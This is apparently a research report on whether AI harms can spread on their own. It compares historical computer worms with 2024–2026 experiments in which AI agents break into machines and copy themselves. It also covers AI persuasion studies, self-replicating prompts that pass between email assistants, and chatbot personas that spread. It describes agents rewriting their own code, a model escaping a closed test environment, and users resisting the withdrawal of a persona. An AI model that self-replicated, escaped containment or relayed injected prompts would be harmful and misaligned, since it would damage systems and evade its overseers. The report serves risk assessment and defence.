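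The cost per machine is also hard to believe. MyDoom infected about 500,000 machines, so $67 billion would mean more than $130,000 per machine, for a worm that mainly produced email and network traffic. Congestion also hurts people whose machines aren't infected, but Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya, which made whole disks unusable, cost only about $17,000 per infection.

The $2.6 billion damage estimate for Code Red and a related worm also deserves caution. Moore and colleagues quote it from a consultancy, and their own measurements show that even counting victims is difficult. They saw two million internet addresses spreading Code Red over two weeks in August 2001, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten minutes. Internet providers often give the same machine a new address, so a simple count of addresses greatly exaggerates the number of infected machines.

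The evidence for NotPetya is better. Crosignani and colleagues, whose 2023 study Halstead and Righetti use, added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies. They then compared those companies' business customers with similar firms and estimated that the customers had lost another $7.3 billion. The total may be too high because competitors probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low because it leaves out governments and all companies in Ukraine.

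Halstead and Righetti settle on an estimate of about $10 billion in damage. A cruder method gives only $2.6 billion, but it relies on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that nobody has been able to verify.

They estimate that WannaCry caused $1 billion to $4 billion in damage, and use about $1 billion as their headline figure. They extrapolated the low end from £6 million in losses at English hospitals and have little confidence in it. For the high end, they assumed that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, although WannaCry did less damage to the machines it infected. They still think that WannaCry and NotPetya may be the most expensive cyberattacks ever.

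Both could have been worse. Halstead and Righetti used four methods to estimate the damage from a worst-case version of either worm in 2017.

| Method | Damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let WannaCry keep doubling for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Ignores defenders and the falling number of targets |
| Apply NotPetya's claimed cost to Ukraine's economy to the whole world | $408 billion | Relies on the finance minister's claim |
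| Replace 5% of the world's computers, the share NotPetya reportedly destroyed in Ukraine | $25 billion | Leaves out lost business |
| Use scenarios for a global ransomware worm from the insurance market Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion | Assumes that the worm arrives by email, and explains some calculations poorly |

Overall, they judge that damage on the order of $100 billion was plausible. They discount the highest results partly because damage doesn't rise in proportion to infections. A company with a tenth of its machines infected may have to shut down, so infecting the rest adds less damage. Security has also improved since 2017, and for a worm released today they use a range of $10 billion to roughly $150 billion.

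The $100 billion figure is therefore about ten times the highest reasonably careful estimate of the damage from any worm. It also rests mostly on a judgement about which extrapolations to trust. The kill switch shows that WannaCry came close to infecting many more machines, but nobody knows how quickly their owners would have disconnected them.

### Why individuals stopped launching major worms

Thirteen of the 17 worms in Johansmeyer's dataset date from 1999 to 2004. Halstead and Righetti attribute eight of those to individual hackers, some only tentatively. These worms could take little work to make. ILOVEYOU, released in 2000, took one person an estimated two weeks and infected about 50 million machines. It usually arrived in an email from someone the recipient knew, and according to GAO's *Information Security*, it spread only if the recipient opened the attachment.

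The motives of many early worm authors are unknown. The creators of ILOVEYOU and the 2004 worm Sasser apparently wanted to prove their skill, while SoBig's author may have wanted money from spam. So many hackers could write a worm that a few with such motives were enough to cause several major outbreaks a year.

Software companies then made worms much harder to write. Microsoft introduced regular patches in 2003 in response to major worms. The following year, a change to the update settings in Windows XP raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. By then Microsoft's email filter was also catching more than 90% of spam, which closed off the route most early worms had used. One study found that the average piece of malicious software took about one month of a person's work to write in 2000 and ten months in 2018.

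Fear of punishment probably explains less of the decline. Morris received three years of probation, a $10,050 fine and 400 hours of community service, according to PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony*. His conviction didn't prevent the wave of worms that began about a decade later.

Criminal groups could still build worms, and they released Storm Worm in 2007 and Conficker in 2008. But a worm that spreads everywhere attracts police attention in many countries, and bargaining with thousands of small victims takes more work than extorting a few rich ones. WannaCry's ransom addresses received only about $250,000, partly because of errors in its payment system. North Korea later stole up to $1.5 billion from one cryptocurrency exchange.

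Governments are the most skilled attackers but usually have little reason to cause indiscriminate damage. A worm may hit their allies or their own companies, and it exposes hacking methods they could have kept for spying. War and heavy sanctions weaken these reasons for restraint, which fits the two governments responsible for the 2017 worms.

The evidence for a shift from individuals to states is limited to two worms from the same year, both built with tools from the same leak. Exaggerated damage figures could also make the decline look steeper than it was. Halstead and Righetti say they found no reason to think that exaggeration changed over time, but they trace many of the inflated early figures to Mi2g, whose estimates may have pushed some early worms over the dataset's $800 million threshold.

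Infection counts are firmer evidence of a decline. Six worms released before 2005 each infected more than a million machines. Storm Worm and Conficker later did the same, but no worm in the dataset released after 2008 did.

### Concentrated damage and poor control

Most worms did limited damage. Moore and colleagues mention several released between 1988 and mid-2001 that never spread far, and only four of the 17 worms on Johansmeyer's list of the worst cases destroyed or locked data. A few worms may account for most of the total cost, but that is less certain. If the early cost estimates are 30 times too high, as the comparison for 2003 suggests, NotPetya cost more than all the major attacks of 2003 combined. If they are only ten times too high, SoBig and MyDoom each cost more than $6 billion, which is roughly comparable to NotPetya.

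The makers often failed to control how their worms spread. Morris misjudged how fast his would spread, Conficker spread too widely for its makers to use safely, and NotPetya damaged companies in Russia. Code Red is a partial exception because it stopped spreading on schedule, although it started again the next month.

Coding mistakes also made some worms spread less or do less harm. One limited the spread of the first version of Code Red, and another stopped SirCam, a 2001 email worm, from filling its victims' hard drives. Halstead and Righetti expect that AI could help attackers avoid such mistakes. If so, past damage would be a poor guide to what a similar worm could do without them.

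## Can AI systems copy themselves from machine to machine?

The worms in that history all used attack methods that people chose before release. An AI worm could work out how to enter each machine as it went, but it would have to carry a language model or stay connected to one.

In 2023, METR gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. Its researchers built four simple agents and tested them on 12 relevant tasks, but the agents could complete only the easiest. Google and OpenAI later tested their own models and also concluded that the models were a long way from copying themselves.

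### Copying without breaking in

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves when told to, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. Copying took about 30 steps, mostly writing code and typing commands, which language models already did well.

In March 2025, the same team reported that 11 of 32 AI systems succeeded without a detailed procedure to follow, including some with models as small as 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). One model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The team ran only ten trials per model, so that model's true success rate could plausibly be from 40% to 89%.

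In the Fudan studies, the models already had access to the place where the copy would go, so they did not have to break in. Every user of an open-weight model installs it on a computer they control, and this harms nobody. The studies showed that fairly small models could copy themselves under these conditions, but they did not test the harder step of getting onto somebody else's machine.

### Testing the parts separately

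Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute divided replication into four parts in *RepliBench*: acquiring resources, extracting a model's weights, installing a copy on new computers and keeping it running there. They wrote 201 tasks and tested five models in 2025, none of which could do everything. The institute describes results for seven models, which did well at obtaining computing power, for instance by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out, but did worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

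On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This is a lenient standard, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts would meet it.

The AI Security Institute points out that even a perfect score on the separate steps would not guarantee that a model could complete the whole replication process. Mistakes accumulate over a long task. If replication took ten steps and a model got each one right 90% of the time, it would complete all ten only about 35% of the time.

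Failure at a step is more informative than success, because a model that can't do a necessary step can't replicate. But the step has to be necessary, and logging in to the target machine isn't always. In one test in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, agents logged in to the target in only 79% of runs but took full control of it in 94%, because the flaw in that machine gave them another way in.

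Tests also need to give the model software that lets it show what it can do. Guan and colleagues list RepliBench among the evaluations that had rated small open-weight models too weak to be dangerous. They then built a working worm around such a model by adding software that supplied the technical knowledge the model lacked. A finding that a model can't copy itself therefore applies to the model together with the software around it, and may stop being true when somebody writes better software.

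It may also go out of date as models improve. Models' success rate on the institute's replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although its evaluators did not see any model try to replicate without being prompted.

### Breaking in first

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the break-in and the copying together. Its *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, covers more than 1,000 runs. The researchers told an agent to break into a particular machine and install a working model there. A run succeeded if the new copy could answer questions.

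| Model | Took full control of the machine | Left a working copy | Left a working copy, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 58% | 33% | 27% |

The first two columns of results leave out runs in which the model refused. This matters most for models that refused often. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of the runs it attempted, but it refused 46 of 82, so its overall rate was 15%. Leaving out refusals makes sense for estimating what a determined attacker could do with an open-weight model, because further training can remove its refusals, but it makes less sense for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

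Claude's improvement from 6% to 81% in less than a year came from getting much better at routine installation work on an unfamiliar machine, and had almost nothing to do with hacking. Opus 4 already took full control of the machine every time, but it moved the model's files in only eight of the 35 runs in which it found them, while Opus 4.6 moved them in all 35. Each machine had a single planted flaw that was easy to exploit, so the test could not reveal any difference in hacking ability between the Claude models.

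The 81% is Claude's success rate at installing a different model, Qwen3.5-122B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Palisade had Claude and GPT models install Qwen because they can't reach their own weights. It treated the result as an upper estimate of what open-weight models might achieve as they catch up. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, and the best of them succeeded a third of the time.

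Palisade also tested whether the copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B left a working copy in 19% of runs against the first machine, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The machines had different flaws, so the decline may be due more to the targets than to any weakness in the copies. The researchers saved each successful copy and used it to start many new runs, so these rates do not measure how often an unbroken chain of copies would succeed. In a stricter version, where the agent had to start the next attack itself, 2 of 32 runs produced a working copy.

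Palisade did record one unbroken chain. The researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second machine and installed itself there, and that copy did the same to the third, and so on. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes to reach the fourth machine, where the researchers stopped it. This run shows that a chain is possible but is little evidence of how often one would succeed. Each machine also held the address of the next target, so no copy had to look for one.

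Palisade later extrapolated from its measurements with a public simulator. According to The Decoder, Opus produced 13,000 copies within 12 hours in the simulation, which works out to a doubling about every 53 minutes. The researchers call this an upper limit. It assumes an endless supply of targets, whereas Slammer ran short of them within minutes. It also assumes that the copies are as capable as Opus, but in the experiment Opus installed the weaker Qwen model.

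### A worm on a simulated company network

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, reported on a worm that had to find its own targets. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and small internet-connected devices. The worm started on one machine with no information about the others, and nobody intervened for seven days. The team repeated this 15 times.

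On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. (The paper reports that it took control of 73.8% of machines, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% seems to be a share of the flaws identified.) The longest chain of copies in a run averaged five generations and reached seven at most.

The team used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. Infected machines with a suitable GPU ran their own copy of the model. The rest ran only the worm's program and sent queries to a machine that had the model. So the 20.4 copies are copies of the worm, and the model was copied to fewer machines. At the start of each run, the worm relied on GPUs outside the network, which the team assumed the worm had captured earlier.

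In METR's description of replication, a model has to earn the money to keep itself going. A worm that steals its computing power doesn't need to, and it doesn't depend on an AI company that could close its account.

Individual attacks often failed, and Guan and colleagues call the agents' execution "fundamentally fragile". The worm spread anyway because its copies kept returning to difficult machines until an attack worked. A success rate for single attempts, like those in Palisade's results, can therefore understate how far a persistent worm would get. But the copies in this experiment could keep trying unhindered, since no defender removed a copy or repaired a machine during the week, and the team had installed no software to detect or block attacks.

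The worm spread slowly by historical standards. It went from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling every 38 hours on average, compared with about 1.2 hours for WannaCry. A real defender would have had days to notice it, and the worm did nothing to hide.

The most worrying result is that the worm exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended, by reading public security notices during the run. This partly supports the argument by Guan and colleagues that patching would not halt an AI worm. But the planted weaknesses were either published flaws, some of them many years old, or ordinary mistakes such as poor configuration. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that the worm could enter a fully updated and properly configured machine. It suggests that defenders would have to fix more weaknesses sooner.

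Several times, the agent also rewrote its own code after an attack or a copying attempt failed. The team had thought safeguards inside the virtual machines might fail, so it enforced the isolation from outside, where the agent had no access. The team also left details of the worm out of the paper and restricted access to the code.

### Small models on cheap devices

Both Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm needed machines with powerful GPUs. Relatively few servers on the internet have them, which limits how far such a model could spread. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a model could replicate itself on much cheaper hardware. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their answer combines several experiments that each tested something different.

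In one experiment, which tested only whether a model could run, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box had enough memory for the whole model. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second (Saxton 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). At that speed, a 300-word answer takes roughly 17 minutes.

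In another experiment, an agent using the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B got a different model, Llama 3.1-8B, running on eight of nine types of hardware, according to the security company Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026). When agents left notes for later copies, their success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, made no measurable difference.

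Only the third experiment tested spread. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted a worm on one. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but couldn't combine them, Nolan reports.

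In the experiments, GLM-5.2 could spread, but it is considerably larger than the models meant for cheap devices, and none of the models that could run on those devices spread. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that they don't have a complete replicator. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, with small replicators possible soon afterwards.

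This forecast is about a small model matching GLM-5.2 in a simplified test. The target devices accepted commands from anyone on the network without a login, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 in this test would still need a way into devices that require a password.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, was harsher. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. He objected to the missing login and to the researchers' own software launching the agents and telling them to spread. He is right that the experiments don't demonstrate a working replicator. His objection about the instruction is weaker, because a criminal who released an AI worm would also launch it and tell it to spread. How much the missing login matters depends on how many real devices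 have the same weakness. Some do, but the experiment didn't measure how many.

A replicator of this kind would spread slowly. Red Code reports Anthropic's estimates that preparing a device would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with the model that ran on the TV boxes. If every infected device prepared another in that time and none failed, the number of infected devices would double every one to six days. Growing from one device to a million would take 20 doublings, or between three weeks and four months. Real growth would be slower, since some attempts fail and people unplug infected devices. Still, Anthropic's researchers think even a slow replicator would be hard to shut down once it had started spreading.

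Saxton tried a smaller model at home, on a single-board computer with 4 GB of memory that already controlled some of the lights. The board had enough spare memory for a model with one billion parameters, but not for the four-billion version. The small model passed six of eight simple checks. When asked to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of permitted devices, it issued the command anyway. The test used only six prompts on one evening and did not test replication, but a model that makes such mistakes would struggle with the long series of steps that replication requires.

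### How the experiments compare

People told the agents to replicate in all of these experiments, so the results show what the agents can do but don't establish whether they would try without being told. The experiments differed considerably in what the agents had to overcome and what they copied.

| Experiment | Obstacles | What the agent copied | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024 and 2025 | None, since the agent already had access | Itself | One |
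| Palisade, May 2026 | One easy flaw per machine, no defences | Itself (Qwen), or a Qwen model (Claude and GPT) | Three |
| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | One or more planted flaws per machine, no active defence | The worm's program, and the model where a GPU could run it | Up to seven |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | No login on the target devices | Another model | Enough to reach eight devices |

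Success rates from different studies can't be combined to show a trend. Fudan's 90% and Palisade's 33% both describe open-weight models copying themselves, but the later figure, Palisade's, is lower because the task included a break-in. Toronto's 62% is the share of a network that many copies reached in a week of repeated attempts. Comparing successive Claude models within Palisade's results is sounder, because they faced the same machine and task.

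The information a copy inherits may matter as much as how often copying works. A perfect copy of a worm repeats the original's mistakes. In Anthropic's setup test, however, later generations did better because earlier ones had left them notes. New copies of the Toronto worm received information about the remaining targets and shared any passwords they found. With this kind of sharing, R could rise over the first few generations, whereas the epidemic models assume that each case is as infectious as the last until hosts run short or people respond.

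The weights could also change. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) studied small models that reproduce by copying and mutating their weights, or by training a successor. Selection improved the models and adapted them to narrow tasks. It also lowered their mutation rate, which a language model can reduce to zero, and this may stop its evolution. Hintze did not test spread between machines, and found that replicating a large model by having it teach a successor is not yet technically or economically feasible. For now, copies are more likely to improve through shared notes than through evolution.

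### From the laboratory to real networks

Palisade's researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding machines that an agent can reach, break into and use to run a model. Their experiment skipped this search. The largest Qwen model is also about 119 GB, so copying it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than two and a half hours, and the target machine needs enough disk space and GPU memory for it.

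Scarce targets lower the reproduction number. Qwen3.5-122B had a 9% success rate against Palisade's second machine. At that rate, a copy needs about 11 suitable targets to produce one new copy on average, compared with one or two at 81%. If only one server in 50 were suitable, a copy would have to examine about 560 servers at the 9% rate and 62 at the 81% rate. A fast scan might cover that many, but the extra activity would give defenders more chances to notice it.

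Real companies also have defences that the test environments lacked. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared those environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought the research was valuable but that the outcome might look much less alarming on a company network with even medium monitoring. Palisade acknowledges that its machines had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and that they stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them, so an attacker would usually need further steps. Other experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about an AI system running wild than about criminals automating familiar hacking techniques, which would mostly be a bounded harm.

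Some of the simplifications bias the results downward. Palisade's researchers didn't train any model for replication or tune their software to a particular open-weight model, and the Toronto team deliberately left out improvements that would have helped its worm hide. The use of easy flaws in the tests may also matter less for the strongest models. Palisade cites an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos found and exploited real flaws and escaped from a closed test environment, though it did not copy its weights.

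Cheap devices are numerous and some are badly protected, but they are slow. If a copy needs 40 hours to prepare one new device, it has to survive for more than 40 hours on average for R to exceed 1, even if every attempt succeeds. On a server where the same job takes an hour, it has to survive for more than an hour on average. None of these experiments measured how long a copy would last once somebody started looking for it, so they cannot give a value of R for a real network.

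## Can persuasion or text written by AI spread on its own?

Text can spread without breaking into anything, because readers may pass it on willingly. If a chatbot talks someone into a false belief, the harm is bounded unless that person persuades others, and it keeps growing only if each person persuaded convinces more than one other on average (R above 1).

### Persuading one person

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, AI systems and people tried to change participants' opinions on British policy questions. On a 100-point scale, ordinary members of the public moved opinions 4.7 points more than an unrelated chat did, elite competitive debaters 8.3 points more and AI about 13 points more. In the fourth, AI was more than three times as effective as professional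 canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

The AI systems' advantage came largely from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply on average, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems' replies to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

Someone convinced by such a conversation has to make the case to others without the chatbot. Each AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims, more than most people would remember. If the convinced person argues about as well as the ordinary people in the experiment, they will move the next person by 4.7 points. They may do better with friends, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective.

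Forwarding the chatbot's own words would preserve more of their persuasive effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single AI-written message, so the message alone has roughly two-thirds of the conversation's effect.

The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This limits slow word of mouth more than online sharing, because people can share something online within minutes of reading it.

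The experiments didn't test any of these routes. Hackenburg and colleagues measured participants' opinions, donations and ratings of the conversation, but not whether participants tried to persuade anyone else.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to ordinary chatbot use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some participants, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. On the underlying attitude scale, the open conversation had about ten times the effect.

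The weak result for covert persuasion suggests that a large part of the difficulty is getting people into a persuasive conversation. Recommendations from friends could help, but these results also concern participants' own attitudes and don't estimate how often one user would recruit another.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI is persuading people outside experiments on the scale that laboratory results might suggest. Covert persuasion is hard to detect, so this doesn't rule out many small effects. The lack of evidence is a stronger reason to doubt that a message is spreading widely from person to person, because public sharing leaves a record.

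### From believing to sharing

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did ask people what they would share. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), they had AI systems argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. In the last of four experiments, 1,272 Americans wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to publish it. The table gives the results for participants whose AI system was told to promote the theory.

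| Model | Change in belief (points out of 100) | Change in share who would post in favour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow its instructions and argued against the theory. The other three models clearly increased belief in it, but none of the increases in posting was statistically significant. The increases for Claude and Grok were close to significant, and with only about 160 people in each group, they could still reflect a real effect.

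Arguing against the theories had a much larger effect on sharing. Across all four models, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say publicly because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, AI-written corrections may have a better chance of spreading than AI-written conspiracy theories.

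The experiment measured intentions to publish mock posts, because the researchers didn't want to circulate conspiracy theories. Stated intentions are a reasonable guide to what people share, but the experiment covers only the step from a conversation to a post. Further spread would depend on how many readers repost it.

Persuasion scores can't fill this gap. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which measured both attitudes and behaviour, as evidence that AI's effects on the two can be uncorrelated. People's beliefs about who wrote a text may also matter. In an experiment described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, participants were more willing to share arguments against their own views when they believed AI had written those arguments.

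### Why most posts stay small

The best evidence about reposting predates modern chatbots. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) traced nearly a billion cascades on Twitter from 2011 and 2012. Each cascade consisted of an original post linking to a news story, video, image or petition, and all the reposts that followed from it.

The data contain about 1.2 billion postings, so the average cascade consisted of the original post and 0.2 repostings. In a branching process, that corresponds to an R of a little under 0.2. Suppose 100 conversations with a chatbot led to nine extra posts, as the results for Claude and Grok suggest. At this R, those nine would grow to a total of about 11 before the spread stopped.

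Over 99% of cascades are tiny and end within one generation. Many followers never see a given post, and most who see it have no particular reason to repost it. People's audiences also overlap, so later reposts often reach people who have already seen the post.

About one cascade in a million became what Goel and colleagues call a "viral hit", but even these didn't necessarily spread from person to person like a disease. An item can also become popular online through one account with a huge following, much as the Super Bowl reaches over 100 million viewers without any of them passing it on. The two processes are hard to tell apart from the total number of postings alone, because both can produce a slow start, a burst of growth and a levelling off.

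Goel and colleagues therefore measured the shape of each cascade by its structural virality, the average number of steps between any two people in it. If one account broadcasts an item and 1,022 others repost it directly, the average is about two steps. If each person instead passes it to two more until 1,023 people have posted it, the average is about 14.

Most cascades had low structural virality, whatever their size. Popularity depended mainly on the size of the largest single broadcast, although some large cascades spread through many generations. A simulated contagion with a low infection rate on a scale-free network reproduced many of these patterns, but not the full variety of cascade shapes.

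An operator who uses AI to run 10,000 fake accounts can create something that looks like an epidemic, but the harm is bounded because the accounts stop posting when the operator stops running them. AI also lowers the cost of writing posts, so people can make more attempts at going viral. Someone who publishes a million ordinary posts might expect one viral hit, even if AI hasn't made any individual post more contagious.

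Twitter in 2012 is an imperfect guide to today's platforms, which use recommendation algorithms to show people posts from strangers. An item can now reach millions of people with little reposting, but the platform can also reduce that reach by changing what it recommends.

### Are falsehoods more contagious?

Some kinds of content spread much better than average. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), examined about 126,000 Twitter cascades of fact-checked rumours. People were 70% more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades commonly reached between 1,000 and 100,000. False stories also passed through more generations of retweets, as a contagious process would.

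Suppose a true story has an R of 0.5 and a false one has an R 70% higher, or 0.85. The true story's cascade would average two postings and the false one's nearly seven, but the false story would still die out.

The rumours in this study had unusually large cascades, averaging about 36 tweets compared with 1.2 in Goel and colleagues' data. Fact-checkers were probably more likely to investigate stories that were already spreading. The results are therefore good evidence that some falsehoods spread through many generations, but they don't reliably indicate how often a new one will.

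Automated accounts sped up true and false stories equally, so Vosoughi and colleagues attributed the greater spread of false stories to human choices. They found that the false stories were more novel, which may have encouraged people to share them. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander later concluded that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in how infectious they are.

*A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) quotes that conclusion and adds that people may share a story without believing it or caring whether it is true, for the same social reasons that they gossip. Costello and colleagues, by contrast, found that people became more convinced but not much more willing to post. A chatbot could therefore be very persuasive without producing anything that spreads, and a silly story could spread widely while convincing almost nobody.

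### When one exposure isn't enough

A person can catch a disease from a single contact, but joining a protest or changing a political view may take encouragement from several people. Researchers call this pattern complex contagion. It makes it much harder for a behavior or view to spread when only a few people start with it.

Suppose that people in a population of a million adopt an idea only after hearing it from two others, and that each adopter tells ten people at random. If 1,000 people already hold the idea, they reach about 10,000 people, but only about 50 hear it twice, so the next generation of adopters is a twentieth of the size. If 50,000 people hold it, about 90,000 hear it at least twice, and the next generation is larger. R therefore depends on how many people already hold the idea, and a small trial in which the idea dies out is weak evidence of what would happen after a large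 broadcast.

Real friendships tend to form close groups, which helps spread ideas that people are more likely to adopt after hearing them more than once. In 2010, the sociologist Damon Centola published an experiment that placed 1,528 people in artificial online networks and tracked who signed up for a health forum. In networks where neighbours shared many of the same contacts, 54% joined, compared with 38% in networks with random connections. A person in a close group is more likely to hear the same suggestion from several friends.

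The same closeness can keep an idea inside the group. *Virality Prediction and Community Structure in Social Networks* (Weng, Menczer and Ahn, 2013) found that most memes on Twitter behaved like complex contagions and stayed concentrated in a few communities. A few viral memes spread between communities like a disease, and the number of communities a meme reached early on helped predict its later popularity.

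AI could make complex contagion easier to start, because fake accounts could supply the second and third exposures that would otherwise have to come from real friends. An operator might need to run these accounts only until enough real people had adopted the idea. This is the most plausible way for AI persuasion to become self-propagating among people, but neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues tested it.

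### Text that spreads between AI systems

An AI system can spread text more reliably than a person, since it may repeat the text exactly and doesn't get bored. Language models receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, and they sometimes treat one as the other. An email assistant might follow an instruction hidden in a message it was only supposed to summarise. If the hidden text also makes the assistant include a copy in the emails it sends, an assistant that receives one may do the same. Researchers call such text a self-replicating prompt.

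In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated self-replicating text on email assistants in a test environment and named it Morris II, after the 1988 Morris worm. The same year, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari showed that such text could pass between cooperating AI agents, even when the agents didn't share all their messages. They also found that labelling messages from other agents reduced the spread when combined with existing safeguards.

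Xiangming Gu and colleagues tested a related attack in a simulation with up to a million agents. They gave one agent an altered image, and almost all the others were carrying it after about 30 rounds of conversation in pairs. The simulated agents used the same model, so an image that worked on one was likely to work on the rest. A real population would be more varied.

These demonstrations are strong evidence that text can replicate through AI systems under favourable conditions, but they don't measure its R in ordinary use. R depends on how many other systems receive each copy and what share of them obey it and send it on. If an infected assistant writes to 50 others before anyone notices, more than one in 50 would have to pass the text on for the outbreak to grow. Requiring a person to approve each outgoing message could reduce that share considerably.

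Developers can also filter a model's messages on their own servers for every user at once, which worm defenders often could not do. But because many assistants rely on the same few models, a prompt that works on one popular model may work on millions of assistants before its developer responds.

### Personas that spread

A longer-lived version of the same idea attracted attention in early 2026, after the spread of personal agents such as Clawdbot, later renamed OpenClaw. Such an agent keeps its instructions and memories in text files and can use whichever language model its owner connects. An agent that copied those files to another machine and restarted itself there would reproduce its personality without copying any model's weights. People called this kind of agent a "personality self-replicator".

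Copying a few text files is much easier than moving the 119 GB model in Palisade's experiment, but a replicator made of text files still needs a model to run on. In the early discussions, some people expected the first such replicators to do little harm because only a few companies offered models good enough for long tasks, and those companies could block them. Blocking a replicator would be harder if it could switch between companies or use an open-weight model.

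The argument is weaker now that open-weight models have sustained a worm for a week on a simulated network. But a persona that can copy itself might still not survive. Changes to its files could make later copies worse, and it would have to avoid detection by the model's provider. Without measurements of how long such agents last or how many working copies they make, any estimate of their reproduction number (R) is speculative.

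Some chatbot personas may already spread through their users. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez described Reddit posts she had collected by people whose chatbots, most often OpenAI's GPT-4o, had taken on similar mystical personas during long conversations. Some users published prompts intended to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. Others formed communities around the personas or campaigned for AI rights.

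If a prompt reliably led new users to publish it too, the persona would be self-propagating, with people carrying it between chatbots. Lopez's examples show that users attempt this, but not how many readers tried a prompt, how often it worked or how many of those readers then posted it. Public posts also overrepresent the most enthusiastic users.

The personas could also be similar because millions of people were talking to the same model, and it produced much the same character in many separate conversations. In that case, the similarities would come from OpenAI's model more than from users passing personas to one another. Both processes could have been at work, and we can't distinguish them using Reddit posts alone.

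Users' attachment to an AI persona can make the persona harder to withdraw, whether or not it spreads. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users objected, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

### Worm or bounded harm?

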